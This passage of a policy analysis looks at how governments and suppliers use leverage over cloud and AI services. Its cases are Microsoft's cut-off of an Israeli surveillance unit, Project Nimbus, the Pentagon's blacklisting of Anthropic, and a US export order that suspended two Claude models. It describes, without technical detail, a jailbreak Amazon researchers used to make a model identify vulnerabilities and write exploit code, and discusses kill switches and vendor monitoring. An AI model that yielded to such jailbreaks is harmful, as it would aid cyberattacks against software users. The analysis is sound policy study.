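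Three intelligence sources told +972 Magazine that the unit had used the archive to plan air strikes in Gaza. AP's *Microsoft reduces Israel's access to cloud and AI products* (2025) reported that the military cross-checked intelligence compiled on Azure with its own AI targeting systems. Microsoft therefore seems to have supplied some of the storage and processing used for targeting, while the military built the targeting systems itself.

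### What Microsoft could see

Microsoft had already investigated once, and in May 2025 it announced that it had found no evidence that the Israeli military had used Azure or Microsoft's AI products to harm people in Gaza (Microsoft, 2025). It also acknowledged that it could not see what customers did with its software on their own servers, or what Israel did on other companies' clouds. After the August article, it hired the law firm Covington & Burling for a second review.

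The investigators examined Microsoft's financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages, but not the military's files, because the company had promised its customers privacy. In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, Brad Smith told staff on 25 September that these records supported parts of the Guardian's reporting, including the Israeli defence ministry's use of Dutch storage and AI services. Microsoft had therefore disabled specified subscriptions used by a unit in the ministry.

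Smith also thanked the Guardian, because its outside sources knew things that Microsoft could not find out without breaking its privacy commitments. Neither review looked at the files, but they reached different conclusions, probably because journalists had made precise allegations that told the second group of investigators what to look for. The United States similarly relied on an insider when Colonel Chang confirmed what Taiwan's nuclear laboratories were doing.

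A cloud company can technically observe much more than a chip seller can, but this case shows that it may be willing to use little of that ability. Some Microsoft employees in Israel may also have known more than headquarters did. An intelligence source told +972 Magazine that when a unit runs out of room for audio files, "you don't have to be a genius" to guess what they are. Ynet's *Microsoft changes its human rights policy* reports that an internal investigation examined conflicts between employees' duties to Microsoft and their support for the IDF. Several employees who managed projects with Unit 8200 had served in it. Globes' *Microsoft Israel chief leaves amid ethical controversy* reports that Microsoft's general manager in Israel left in May 2026 after an investigation into a claim that local management had not been open about the ministry's use of Microsoft's systems.

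### Where the data went

The unit appears to have moved the archive out of the Netherlands within days of the August article, about seven weeks before Microsoft cut off its access. The Guardian's report, carried in the Irish Examiner as *Microsoft blocks Israel’s use of its technology in mass surveillance of Palestinians*, puts the archive at up to 8,000 terabytes. Intelligence sources said the unit planned to use Amazon's cloud instead. Neither Amazon nor the IDF commented.

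Those seven weeks matter in the earlier model. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the archive was worth 3 to the unit, losing Azure without warning would have done it 10 units of harm, and the chance of a cut-off was 0.4. The expected harm is 4, more than the archive's value, so the unit would hold back. If it can count on enough warning to copy its files, the harm from a cut-off is only 5, the expected harm falls to 2, and it goes ahead. Microsoft had a good reason to investigate before punishing a customer, but announcing an investigation publicly also warns the customer to move its files.

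Amazon was an attractive destination because of Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion cloud contract that Google and Amazon signed with Israel in 2021. A +972 investigation, republished by The Wire, describes leaked terms that prohibit the two companies from restricting Israel's use of their services, even when that use breaches their terms of service. A company that restricted Israel's use would face legal action and heavy financial penalties. Israeli officials had foreseen that employees, shareholders or foreign courts might push a supplier to cut Israel off. Google says its acceptable use policy still applies, while Israel's Finance Ministry says the terms are confidential.

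Google knew before it signed the contract that it would have little control over how Israel used its software. An internal report described in The Intercept's *Google Worried It Couldn’t Control How Israel Uses Project Nimbus, Files Reveal* (2025) warned that the company would get "very limited visibility" into that use. A human rights consultancy advised Google to withhold AI tools from the Israeli military. Google signed anyway, expecting to earn $3.3 billion from the project between 2023 and 2027. A second internal report said that Israel could extend the contract to as long as 23 years.

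The Wire reports that accepting such conditions helped Google and Amazon win the contract over Microsoft. If so, competition rewarded the suppliers that gave up their leverage. A buyer that expects to do something controversial can look for a seller that promises never to cut it off, and even one such seller makes the other sellers' rules much less useful.

### Did the unit change its conduct?

The cut-off seems to have changed the unit's supplier more than its surveillance. Military officials told Israeli newspapers that the unit had backed up its data and suffered no operational damage, according to The Times of Israel's *IDF blocked from some Microsoft services* and Berger's (2025) *Microsoft’s Crackdown on Unit 8200 Reveals Tech’s Intermediary Role*. These officials had a strong reason to play down any loss. After the August article, the IDF had also said that Microsoft was not storing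 or processing data for it, which is hard to reconcile with what Microsoft then found.

Some disruption is likely. Israel Hayom (2025) reported that the unit had lost access to large-scale data processing on Azure and expected it to look for alternatives. According to Ynet's *Microsoft’s ban of IDF Unit 8200 raises fears of growing tech boycott*, replacing Microsoft could take months, though rival suppliers were available. Yet one of +972's sources said that the unit could have bought its own servers and processors for much less than it paid to move the data to Microsoft. A customer that can use rival clouds and buy its own hardware can survive losing one supplier. Nobody has shown publicly that the archive reached Amazon, or that the unit stopped collecting calls.

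Microsoft did stop its own participation. Smith had described the aim as "ensuring our services are not used for mass surveillance of civilians", which is narrower than ending the surveillance. The company still supplied the ministry with other cloud and AI services, including translation, according to its *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, released in June 2026. It also promised stricter checks before signing national security contracts and gave employees a way to report concerns anonymously. These changes should help it notice abuse sooner.

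They may also persuade security agencies to switch suppliers. By May 2026 Israeli defence units had already moved a significant part of their cloud infrastructure to Amazon and Google, according to estimates in Globes, leaving Microsoft with mainly simple applications such as desktop software. Both sides reportedly wanted to renew the Microsoft contract on a smaller scale at the end of 2026. The Israel Democracy Institute warned that "the kill switch sits abroad" as Israel moved critical systems to the cloud.

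South Korea gave up its French reprocessing plant in 1976 only after France and Canada sided with the United States. Cutting off cloud services would probably require a similar agreement among Microsoft, Google and Amazon. The US government is the obvious body to impose it, since all three companies are American. Berger suggests that US lawmakers consider whether the federal government should have a say in such decisions. But a government that values the client could just as easily use that say to forbid a cut-off.

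### The five questions for three kinds of supplier

| Question | US government | Microsoft | Google and Amazon under Nimbus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can Israel replace the supply? | Not its aircraft, and many munitions only slowly | Yes, probably within months | With difficulty, if both left |
| Can the supplier see the conduct? | Partly, through close military and intelligence ties | Its own business records, but not the customer's files | Hardly at all, by Google's own account |
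| Would it carry out the threat? | It held one shipment and let other warnings lapse | Yes, once the press had exposed the use | The reported terms penalise them for doing so |
| Is restraint what it wants? | Sometimes, but it set no public rule for AI targeting | Yes, on mass surveillance | Neither has publicly sought it |

The US government had more leverage than Microsoft because Israel could not have fought for long without American weapons. That dependence also made the government reluctant to use its leverage, since a severe cut-off could have weakened an ally under attack from several directions. By February 2026 the two countries were fighting Iran together. Microsoft had no such stake in Israel's success. It stood to lose some sales by restricting service, but it was also under pressure to act. Employees had disrupted its conferences, protesters had entered Smith's office, and investors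 with $80 million in shares had demanded a review. But the pressure had limits, and in December 2025 shareholders rejected a proposal to make the company assess how well its human rights checks worked.

Microsoft's terms also required customers to keep human oversight of its AI services, which was the closest thing to a safety condition in this case. But the requirement applied only to AI that ran on those services, and the Israeli military used its own targeting systems. Washington could have applied its leverage to those systems, because they helped select targets for American-supplied bombs.

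Israel strongly wanted to act after October 2023. Berger thinks Unit 8200's failure to foresee the Hamas attack gave it a reason to adopt more intrusive methods, and several officers told +972 Magazine that the archive of calls had saved Israeli lives. A demand for a longer human check on each target would have threatened these aims less than a demand to abandon the software, but it would still have slowed the bombing. An intelligence officer quoted by Ynet recalled that commanders "were always pressuring us" for more targets.

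## The US government and Anthropic in 2026

Google and Amazon reportedly promised Israel that they would not restrict how it used their cloud services. Early in 2026 the Pentagon demanded a similar promise from Anthropic, the American company that develops the AI model Claude. Anthropic refused, and the Pentagon blacklisted it. In June, within four months of the blacklisting, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to keep its two newest models away from all foreigners, apparently because officials had learned of a way around one model's safeguards.

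Anthropic was the client in both disputes because it needed federal contracts, security clearances and permission to serve customers abroad. But the government also wanted Claude, so each side had something to withhold.

### The Pentagon's demand for "all lawful uses"

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 the two signed an agreement worth up to $200 million over two years. The military used a version called Claude Gov, whose terms allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare". The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) lists these facts as undisputed.

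Anthropic had no technical way to enforce the two prohibitions. It could not read the military's prompts or shut down a model after handing it over, so it would have learned of a breach only if somebody told it. Microsoft was in a similar position with its Israeli customer.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and allow the military and its contractors "all lawful uses" of Claude. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put similar language in every AI contract. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two prohibitions.

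Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave mainly technical reasons for keeping the limits on Claude's use in autonomous warfare and surveillance. He told the Pentagon that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could have grave consequences. He argued that AI enables surveillance that existing law was not written to address, so a promise to stay within the law would not protect Americans enough. He added that Claude might collect more information about them than the user intended. He accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions, and he offered to help it move to another supplier.

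The Pentagon's main argument was that Congress and the courts set the limits on what the military may do, and Hegseth did not want a supplier to add its own. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, also feared that a company with strong views might disable or alter its model during a war. He said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that the military would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits, which a commander under missile attack would hardly have time to do.

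Michael also cited an Anthropic executive's questions to a contractor about how the military had used Claude in an operation. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Anthropic submitted press reports that identified the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. Anthropic suggested that the episode was a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Pentagon that the company did not object to that use of Claude.

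Michael's worry about delay is a good reason to refuse a contract that requires phone calls in an emergency, but a weaker reason to demand permission for mass surveillance, which rarely depends on a decision within minutes. On weapons, the Pentagon could have answered Amodei with test results showing Claude was reliable enough. Instead, Hegseth told Anthropic's representatives on 24 February that their concerns were "understandable" but that other vendors had never raised them.

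At the same meeting he gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the whole government and from everyone affiliated with the Pentagon. He also said he might use the Defense Production Act to declare the company essential to national security and force it to supply Claude without restrictions. This second threat contradicted the first, which treated Claude as too dangerous to use.

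### The blacklist

Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. Both men still expected Anthropic to serve the Pentagon for up to six months while the department found a replacement.

The Pentagon's contract with Anthropic gave it little leverage, because the contract was worth at most $200 million and investors valued the company at more than $900 billion by June. Hegseth tried to make the threat much larger by extending it to thousands of contractors, many of which might use Claude for work unrelated to defence. Anthropic gave the courts evidence of possible cancellations worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC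 v. United States Department of War*.

In the earlier model, a client yields if p × L exceeds B + F, where F is what it expects to lose in later disputes by yielding now. Hegseth had set a deadline and clearly meant to act on it, so p was close to 1. Anthropic still refused, which suggests it valued the two prohibitions very highly or feared what the Pentagon would ask for next. It may also have expected the courts to reduce its losses.

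The Pentagon could escape Anthropic's prohibitions without the company's agreement by switching suppliers. Within hours of the break, OpenAI announced its own deal to supply the Pentagon. In a leaked memo to Anthropic staff, Amodei dismissed the safeguards reported in that deal as "safety theater". Whether or not those safeguards were adequate, Anthropic's limits would no longer bind the military once it had replaced Claude. The government had used its position as a customer to loosen a limit on risky deployment.

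### Two courts and two designations

Hegseth relied on two laws, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts. The courts reached opposite results.

| | California case | Washington, D.C., case |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252, a military procurement law | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Risk it covers | An adversary sabotaging or subverting a national security system | Any person manipulating a product so as to deny its function, as the majority read it |
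| Ruling | For Anthropic on 27 August 2026 | For the Pentagon on 25 September 2026, by two votes to one |
| Latest position | The court set the designation aside | The designation remains in force while Anthropic seeks a rehearing |

The California judge found that the government had illegally retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, and was arguing instead that it could not trust the company. Its conduct made this hard to believe. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth formally designated Anthropic, Michael emailed Amodei that "we are very close here" on contract language. In April officials discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos, a new model that is unusually good at finding flaws in software. News reports said that the National Security Agency, part of the Pentagon, had started using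 the model.

The judge also ruled that Hegseth had no authority to ban contractors from all business with Anthropic, which removed the most damaging part of the threat. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal.

The Washington judges had already refused in April to suspend the other designation. They weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interference with military procurement during a war. In September the majority accepted that Anthropic had noble intentions but held that the 2018 law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it." Anthropic had pointed out that it has no switch to turn off a deployed model. The majority replied that the company shapes each new version through training and that the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped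 in amber." The majority also rejected the retaliation claim because it thought the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its opinions.

The two findings about control are compatible because Anthropic cannot alter a model the military already has but can make the next one less likely to do certain things. The military could test each new version, as it already did before approving Claude models, and keep the old one if it did not like the result. The majority thought a complete break with Anthropic was a permissible alternative to examining every use of Claude by every main contractor.

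Judge Karen Henderson dissented. The 2018 law mentions manipulation alongside sabotage and malicious tampering, and she read it as covering deceptive acts, not a supplier openly enforcing restrictions the government disliked. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would face the same choice: "Agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat".

That warning matters more to other developers than the fate of one contract does. If the majority's reading stands, the Pentagon can exclude any supplier that trains limits into its models, even one that announces them in advance. A company that wants defence work would then have a reason to set fewer limits before anyone asks. Anthropic argues in its request for a rehearing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit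 Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026).

The case was still open in November. Morse (2026) argued in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably rehear the case, because it had reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018. Huamani (2026) reported in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* that, for now, the Pentagon can keep removing Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it for defence work. In September, Michael posted that Anthropic was still a supply-chain risk, a day after Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had spoken about the company, according to the Milwaukee Sun's *Pentagon still considers Anthropic a supply chain risk, official says*.

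While both cases were still pending, the White House extended the Pentagon's position to national security agencies generally. In a memorandum issued on 5 June, it told them to ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can disable an AI system their personnel depend on, or change it without federal approval. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* quotes the provision. Like Israel's reported terms with Google and Amazon, the provision would remove a supplier's leverage over a government customer before any dispute begins.

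### The order of 12 June

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Claude Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few trusted organisations in Project Glasswing, a programme for people who find and fix flaws in important software.

Three days later, at 5:21 p.m. in Washington, Anthropic received a letter from Lutnick. It required the company to apply for a licence before giving any "foreign person" access to either model, wherever that person was. News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report, says the letter threatened civil and criminal penalties and did not explain why the restrictions were necessary.

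The order let Anthropic keep serving Americans, but it took effect at once. The company had no reliable way to check each user's nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone that night. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) noted that its other models were unaffected. The order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees, so some of the people who might have fixed a flaw in a model's safeguards could not use that model.

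### How a letter switched off a model

Lutnick's letter is what export lawyers call an "is-informed" letter. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the Commerce Department can privately inform a company that a particular export now needs a licence. The requirement applies immediately, and the department does not have to publish a draft rule or invite comments. The department also treats the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country, so an export order could apply to a foreign engineer in California.

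Commerce had often used these letters to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular Chinese customers, but the Anthropic letter covered all foreigners worldwide. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* called this breadth unprecedented.

The tool had also never been applied to a running model, and the legal basis for doing so is less certain. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) distinguishes three things the government might be trying to control.

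The first is the model's weights, which fit export law best but which ordinary users never receive. A control on weights alone would have affected foreign staff with access to them and left the service available to the public.

The government might instead be controlling dangerous answers. Export rules cover information needed to develop or use certain controlled items, such as tools for cyberattacks, and a model's output could contain such information. This would justify blocking some answers, but to justify a ban on all foreign use, the government would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not reliably separate those answers from harmless ones.

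The broadest possibility is that using a model over the internet is an export. Commerce had long held that remote computing was not an export, and in January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would bring foreign remote access under export law. Rozenshtein took this as a sign that existing law probably did not cover such access. He still found the government's authority plausible on its face. No court tested it, because Anthropic obeyed the order and negotiated.

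Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, later told Congress that an is-informed letter, unlike a licence application, does not need approval from the State, Defense and Energy Departments (S&P Global, 2026). The lack of this review helps explain how Commerce could act three days after the release and send an order whose practical effect was much wider than its text.

### What Amazon found

The order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies some of its compute. The researchers had found a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets around a model's safeguards. They used it to get Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one. The two sides agree that something like this happened but disagree about how serious it was.

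David Sacks, until recently the White House's chief adviser on AI, gave the fullest defence of the order. He said a partner trusted by both the government and Anthropic had demonstrated a jailbreak that made a cyber weapon work. According to Sacks, officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and the company refused. He said Commerce then acted reluctantly, because Anthropic had "prioritized the continued offering of the consumer model over safety."

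Anthropic described the jailbreak as narrow and the vulnerabilities as minor and already known. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company reported that several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities and that every model it tested, including the small and much older Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the demonstration. Anthropic also said in June that the government had given it only verbal evidence.

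The most important question in the dispute is whether the weaker models can do the same work, because if they can, withdrawing Fable 5 took almost nothing away from attackers. The public evidence favours Anthropic, but it comes from Anthropic's own tests, and the government has not published its assessment. Kessler said officials had independently evaluated the risk, and he pointed to the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers agreed that both the old and new safeguards were extraordinarily strong.

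The order is easier to defend as a precaution. Officials had just learned that someone could get past one safeguard on a model with extraordinary hacking skills, and they could not know at once whether a better technique would unlock the rest of those skills. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a broad jailbreak would do 1,000 units of harm and a three-week pause would do 10. The pause is worthwhile if officials think it has more than a 1 per cent chance of preventing the jailbreak's harm. So a reasonable official could have ordered a pause without believing that Amazon's own finding was dangerous.

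Even this argument does not justify Lutnick's order. The letter restricted only foreigners, although an American criminal could use a jailbreak just as well. It also covered Mythos 5, although the worry was about Fable's safeguards and Anthropic had given Mythos only to selected defenders. A temporary order to block certain cyber requests, or to withdraw Fable while CAISI tested it, would have matched the stated danger better.

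### Who thought the order was right

Hegseth welcomed the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to expel Anthropic. Yann LeCun, Meta's former head of AI research, thought Amodei had brought it on himself by spreading fear about AI. Anthropic called the order disproportionate and warned that applying the same standard to every company would stop nearly all frontier model releases.

Others were more concerned about how the government had acted. Dean Ball, who had advised the Trump administration on AI, found the order "baffling" because the administration had been making it easier to sell advanced chips to China. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, agreed that Anthropic had encouraged calls for control but saw the order as a serious step towards politicising AI. Representative Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee,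 objected that the government was making major policy through private letters to individual companies.

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon made some observers suspect that officials had singled it out. Rozenshtein cited reports that the government had no plans for similar controls on other models with comparable cyber abilities. This difference in treatment doesn't prove a grudge, because Amazon's report was about Anthropic's model. Still, if the aim was to keep dangerous cyber help from foreigners, officials should have tested the competing models too.

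### What changed in eighteen days

Anthropic's technical staff met officials at the Commerce Department on 15 June. On 26 June Lutnick allowed the company to give Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations, including their foreign employees, and to its own foreign staff. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that Fable 5 remained under the original restrictions. On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable 5 became publicly available again the next day.

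In return, Anthropic agreed to look for and fix security risks, to work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. According to the German broadcaster DW, Lutnick wrote that he could reimpose the restrictions if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments. The arrangement resembles the titration Cha describes in Taiwan, because the government restored the supply in stages and kept the power to stop it again.

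Pressman counts restraint as successful if the client modifies its policy, and by that standard the order worked. Anthropic withdrew a model it wanted to sell and changed it before bringing it back. It trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers. The classifier blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 per cent of the time.

The gain in safety was probably modest. The classifier stops a technique that, according to Anthropic's evidence, gave attackers nothing they could not get elsewhere, and it blocks more of programmers' harmless requests. Some of the company's promises extended its existing work. Government testers had helped probe Fable's safeguards before its release, and Anthropic had worked with federal agencies on such tests for nearly two years. Its new commitments to share jailbreak reports quickly and to give testers earlier access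 to models and safeguards may be more useful than the classifier, because they apply to future models too.

The delay hurt defenders who were using Mythos 5 to find flaws before criminals did. Approved American organisations went without the model for two weeks, and on 30 June Anthropic was still negotiating access for other partners at home and abroad. Defenders could still use Anthropic's older models, which reduced the loss, and nobody has published an estimate of how many flaws went unrepaired in the meantime. The order also alarmed allied governments, some of which already relied on Anthropic's models to protect critical systems.

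### Why Anthropic obeyed within hours

Anthropic defied a public ultimatum from the US defence secretary in February, but in June it obeyed a letter from the commerce secretary the evening it arrived, even though it thought the order was a mistake.

The law explains much of the difference. Anthropic was free to decline a contract, even if that angered the Pentagon, but it could have been prosecuted for ignoring an export order. It had recently filed confidentially for a stock market listing, which gave it a strong reason to avoid criminal charges. A foreign chip buyer can look for another seller, but Anthropic, as an American company, had no other export authority to turn to and could not move to another country over a weekend.

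Officials could check compliance almost as easily as a customer could, since they would know if Fable still answered a user in London on Saturday morning. Anthropic could end access from its own servers, so it did not have to recall equipment or persuade customers to stop using Fable. It asked Amazon's cloud service to cut off "all users in all regions", according to the British radio station LBC. Malaysia, by contrast, could not identify the companies that had imported the chips Washington wanted it to police.

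The two demands also differed in substance. In February the Pentagon wanted Anthropic to permit uses that the company thought unsafe or wrong, and accepting would have set a lasting precedent. In June the company had to stop selling two models while it repaired a safeguard, which it could do without giving up a principle. Two days earlier, Amodei had published an essay arguing that the government should be able to block a dangerous model after an independent test. He objected to the lack of a fair process, but not to the government's power to block a model.

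The order may also affect how other developers behave. When a congressman asked how the government could make the next company cooperate with a voluntary scheme, Kessler answered that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" to limit their models. If Drezner is right about hidden threats, the order's largest effect may be on releases that other companies delay or change without any public dispute. Fear of a similar order could lead a company to avoid telling the government about a flaw, because a report of one had just cost a competitor nearly three weeks of sales.

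### From letters to law

Kessler's voluntary scheme comes from an executive order that Trump signed on 2 June, ten days before the letter. The order directs agencies to set up a framework that lets developers give the government access to a frontier model up to 30 days before release. Officials and the developer would also choose trusted partners for early access.

Review before release would avoid the worst feature of the Fable episode, in which customers lost a model they had already started relying on. Testers could report a jailbreak while the developer still had time to fix it. But Anthropic had worked with government testers in the weeks before the launch, and Commerce still forced it to withdraw the model, so a developer may reasonably ask what it gains from volunteering. In the earlier patron-client model, a client that expects punishment even when it behaves well has less reason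 to behave well. The order would give developers a stronger incentive to volunteer if those that passed the review could count on keeping their models available unless somebody found a new and serious danger.

Congress could provide that assurance. The Remote Access Security Act would settle whether export law covers foreign use of American technology over the internet, but it would not by itself define when a model is too dangerous to offer. Members have proposed other bills to create a regulator that could block dangerous frontier models. None of these bills had become law by early December 2026.

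A statute would need a standard for judging jailbreaks, because no safeguard stops all of them. Anthropic is drafting such a standard with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. It would score a jailbreak on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how hard it is to find. The jailbreak Amazon found would score very low on the first measure if Anthropic's tests are right. A government would be unwise to adopt the scale unchanged, since the companies writing it also sell the models, but it could use the same measures and set its own thresholds.

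The chip rule of November 2026 removed the standing controls on the weights of advanced models. For now, BIS can still send another letter, which is the government's most flexible tool but a less predictable one. Developers therefore know that the government can stop a release, but they have no published standard for when it would.

### The five questions for a domestic developer

Anthropic could replace the Pentagon's money much more easily than it could replace permission to operate. It still had a very large commercial business after losing defence contracts. The export order threatened that business directly, and no other government could have issued the licence.

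How easily the government could monitor Anthropic depended on what it needed to know. It could see immediately whether Fable was on sale, but it relied on Amazon's researchers to find a flaw in a safeguard. In the Pentagon dispute, Anthropic wanted to limit risky uses but could see almost nothing of what the military did with Claude.

Both threats were credible because the government carried them out within days, but keeping the penalties in place was harder. Officials were discussing Mythos with Anthropic less than two months after Trump said the government would never do business with the company again. A long ban on Fable might have shaken confidence in the American AI industry, which gave the administration a reason to settle quickly. Anthropic had some leverage over the government in both disputes, but a company preparing to go public loses money every day it waits to use such leverage.

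The government wanted restraint in only one of the two disputes. In February it used a supply tie to remove limits on surveillance and weapons. In June it made a developer change the safeguards on a model already in use. Its apparent aim was to prevent cyberattacks, though bad feeling left over from February may also have played a part. It did not seek anything comparable to the June change in its known dealings with the UAE, Malaysia or Israel.

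Anthropic wanted to keep Fable on sale, but not enough to risk prosecution, and it could satisfy the government by doing more of something it already believed in. It had resisted much more strongly in February, when the Pentagon was asking it to take part in uses that it thought Claude could not perform safely. Even losing every federal customer did not change its mind.

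## How dependent states reduce their dependence

In June 2026, most of Anthropic's foreign customers lost access to its newest public model for less than three weeks. Their governments learned that Washington could cut off such a model overnight, and they now have a reason to prepare for another cut-off. Those preparations would also protect them against later threats to cut off access, including threats meant to stop something dangerous.

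The earlier model shows how this happens. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a client would lose 10 if its supply stopped, and that it could spend 0.5 on substitutes that would cut the loss to 5. If it sees a 5 per cent chance of a cut-off unrelated to its own conduct, the substitutes save it 0.25 on average and are not worth buying. After an episode like the one in June, it might put the chance at 15 per cent. The substitutes would then save it 0.75 on average, so it would buy them.

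Now suppose the same client considers a risky deployment worth 2, which would raise the chance of a cut-off by 30 percentage points. Without substitutes, the client would have expected to lose another 3 and would have held back. Because it has them, it expects to lose only another 1.5, so it goes ahead. The substitutes have made the patron's threat too weak to stop the deployment, even though the client had no dangerous plans when it bought them.

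### Chokepoints and the Galileo precedent

The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman described in 2019 how a state at the hub of a global network can turn its position into power. The state can cut others off from the network (the chokepoint effect) or watch the traffic (the panopticon effect). Their examples were financial messaging and the internet. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) applies their account to AI. A model that runs on American servers could give Washington both kinds of power. A client that moves its work to a model on its own machines escapes both, so this kind of hedging lowers not only L but also p, the chance that the patron sees and punishes a deployment.

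Satellite navigation is the closest precedent. For years the United States deliberately made the civilian signal of its Global Positioning System (GPS) less accurate. It stopped in 2000 but kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis. Europe then paid for its own system, Galileo, while Russia revived GLONASS and China built BeiDou. Woodward and Rogoyski put the combined cost at tens of billions of dollars.

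Europe built its own satellite navigation system, Galileo, without the United States ever having to cut off its access to GPS, so a patron can lose leverage it has hardly used. But Galileo offered its first services only in 2016, and Europe depended on GPS until then. A client that decides to build its own alternative to a patron's AI may face a similar wait.

### What allies said after the June order

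France's president, Emmanuel Macron, warned that European governments could not build on models that someone might switch off overnight, according to Woodward and Rogoyski. Former prime minister Édouard Philippe compared AI to electricity and said that if others control infrastructure, they can unplug it. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, wanted the EU to work with countries such as Canada, Australia and Singapore (Fortune, *Anthropic shutdown sparks global scramble for sovereign AI*, 2026). The French and German economy ministries called for European AI sovereignty at a Paris technology fair (Davies, *France and Germany call for European AI sovereignty at VivaTech*, 2026).

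Macron's first practical step was to try to regain access to the American models. At the G7 summit on 17 June, he discussed access through "trusted partners" with other leaders and the heads of AI companies, according to Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models* (2026). WOKV reported that he called it a "good thing" that American officials saw the danger in frontier models, but criticised their response as "strictly nationalist". He would have had less reason to negotiate if he had an adequate substitute, so the episode shows how much leverage the United States still had.

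Christakis, a law professor at Grenoble, gives the best reply to the accusation of an American "kill switch". He argues in *The Anthropic episode* that the export-control order on Anthropic's models was not aimed at allies. Officials reportedly first asked Anthropic to withdraw the models for everyone, including Americans. When they decided to compel the company, export control was the strongest tool immediately available, and it works by restricting foreigners. Americans lost the models too, and the nationality rule probably came from the law officials used.

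That account of the motive is persuasive, but it should not reassure a foreign government much. If Washington can cut off its allies without meaning to single them out, an ally cannot protect itself by behaving well. This kind of risk makes the substitutes in the example worth buying.

### Plans, money and working systems

The speeches left open who would pay. Within days of the order, Euronews (2026) reported that European capitals were still far from united on how far to go or how much to spend. Much of the excitement concerned the French developer Mistral, which was reportedly in talks to raise $3.5 billion from investors rather than through a government programme.

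Governments had begun hedging well before June. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, launched an index of "sovereign AI" in April 2026 and updated it in August. It counts government-backed projects that put public money into domestic compute, models or data. *Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (CNAS, 2026) reports that the total rose from one in January 2023 to 184, in 67 countries, by mid-2026. Governments started 51 of them in the second half of 2025 and 41 in the first half of 2026. The data end in June, so they cannot show whether the order sped up this hedging. An earlier CNAS article (2026) said that many countries were hedging in case Washington restricted access or used their dependence as leverage.

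The projects vary widely in size. According to CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, the UAE and Japan account for nearly two-thirds of the investment that governments have disclosed, and most countries outside the top ten have disclosed no more than a few hundred million dollars. These totals mix announced plans with money already spent. The table separates the two where the sources allow it.

| Client | Plans and commitments | Already working by mid-2026 | What it still needs from abroad |
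|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | £2 billion to expand public compute twentyfold by 2030 | About ten times the public compute of a year earlier | Chips and frontier models |
| European Union | A target of €200 billion, with four or five sites of about 100,000 chips each | Smaller public supercomputers | Chips |
| UAE | A 5-gigawatt campus | The Falcon open-weight models and a government cloud with more than 4,000 Nvidia chips | American chips |
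| South Korea | State-funded models built from scratch | A.X K1, an open-weight model with 519 billion parameters | Nvidia chips, on which its developer trained it |

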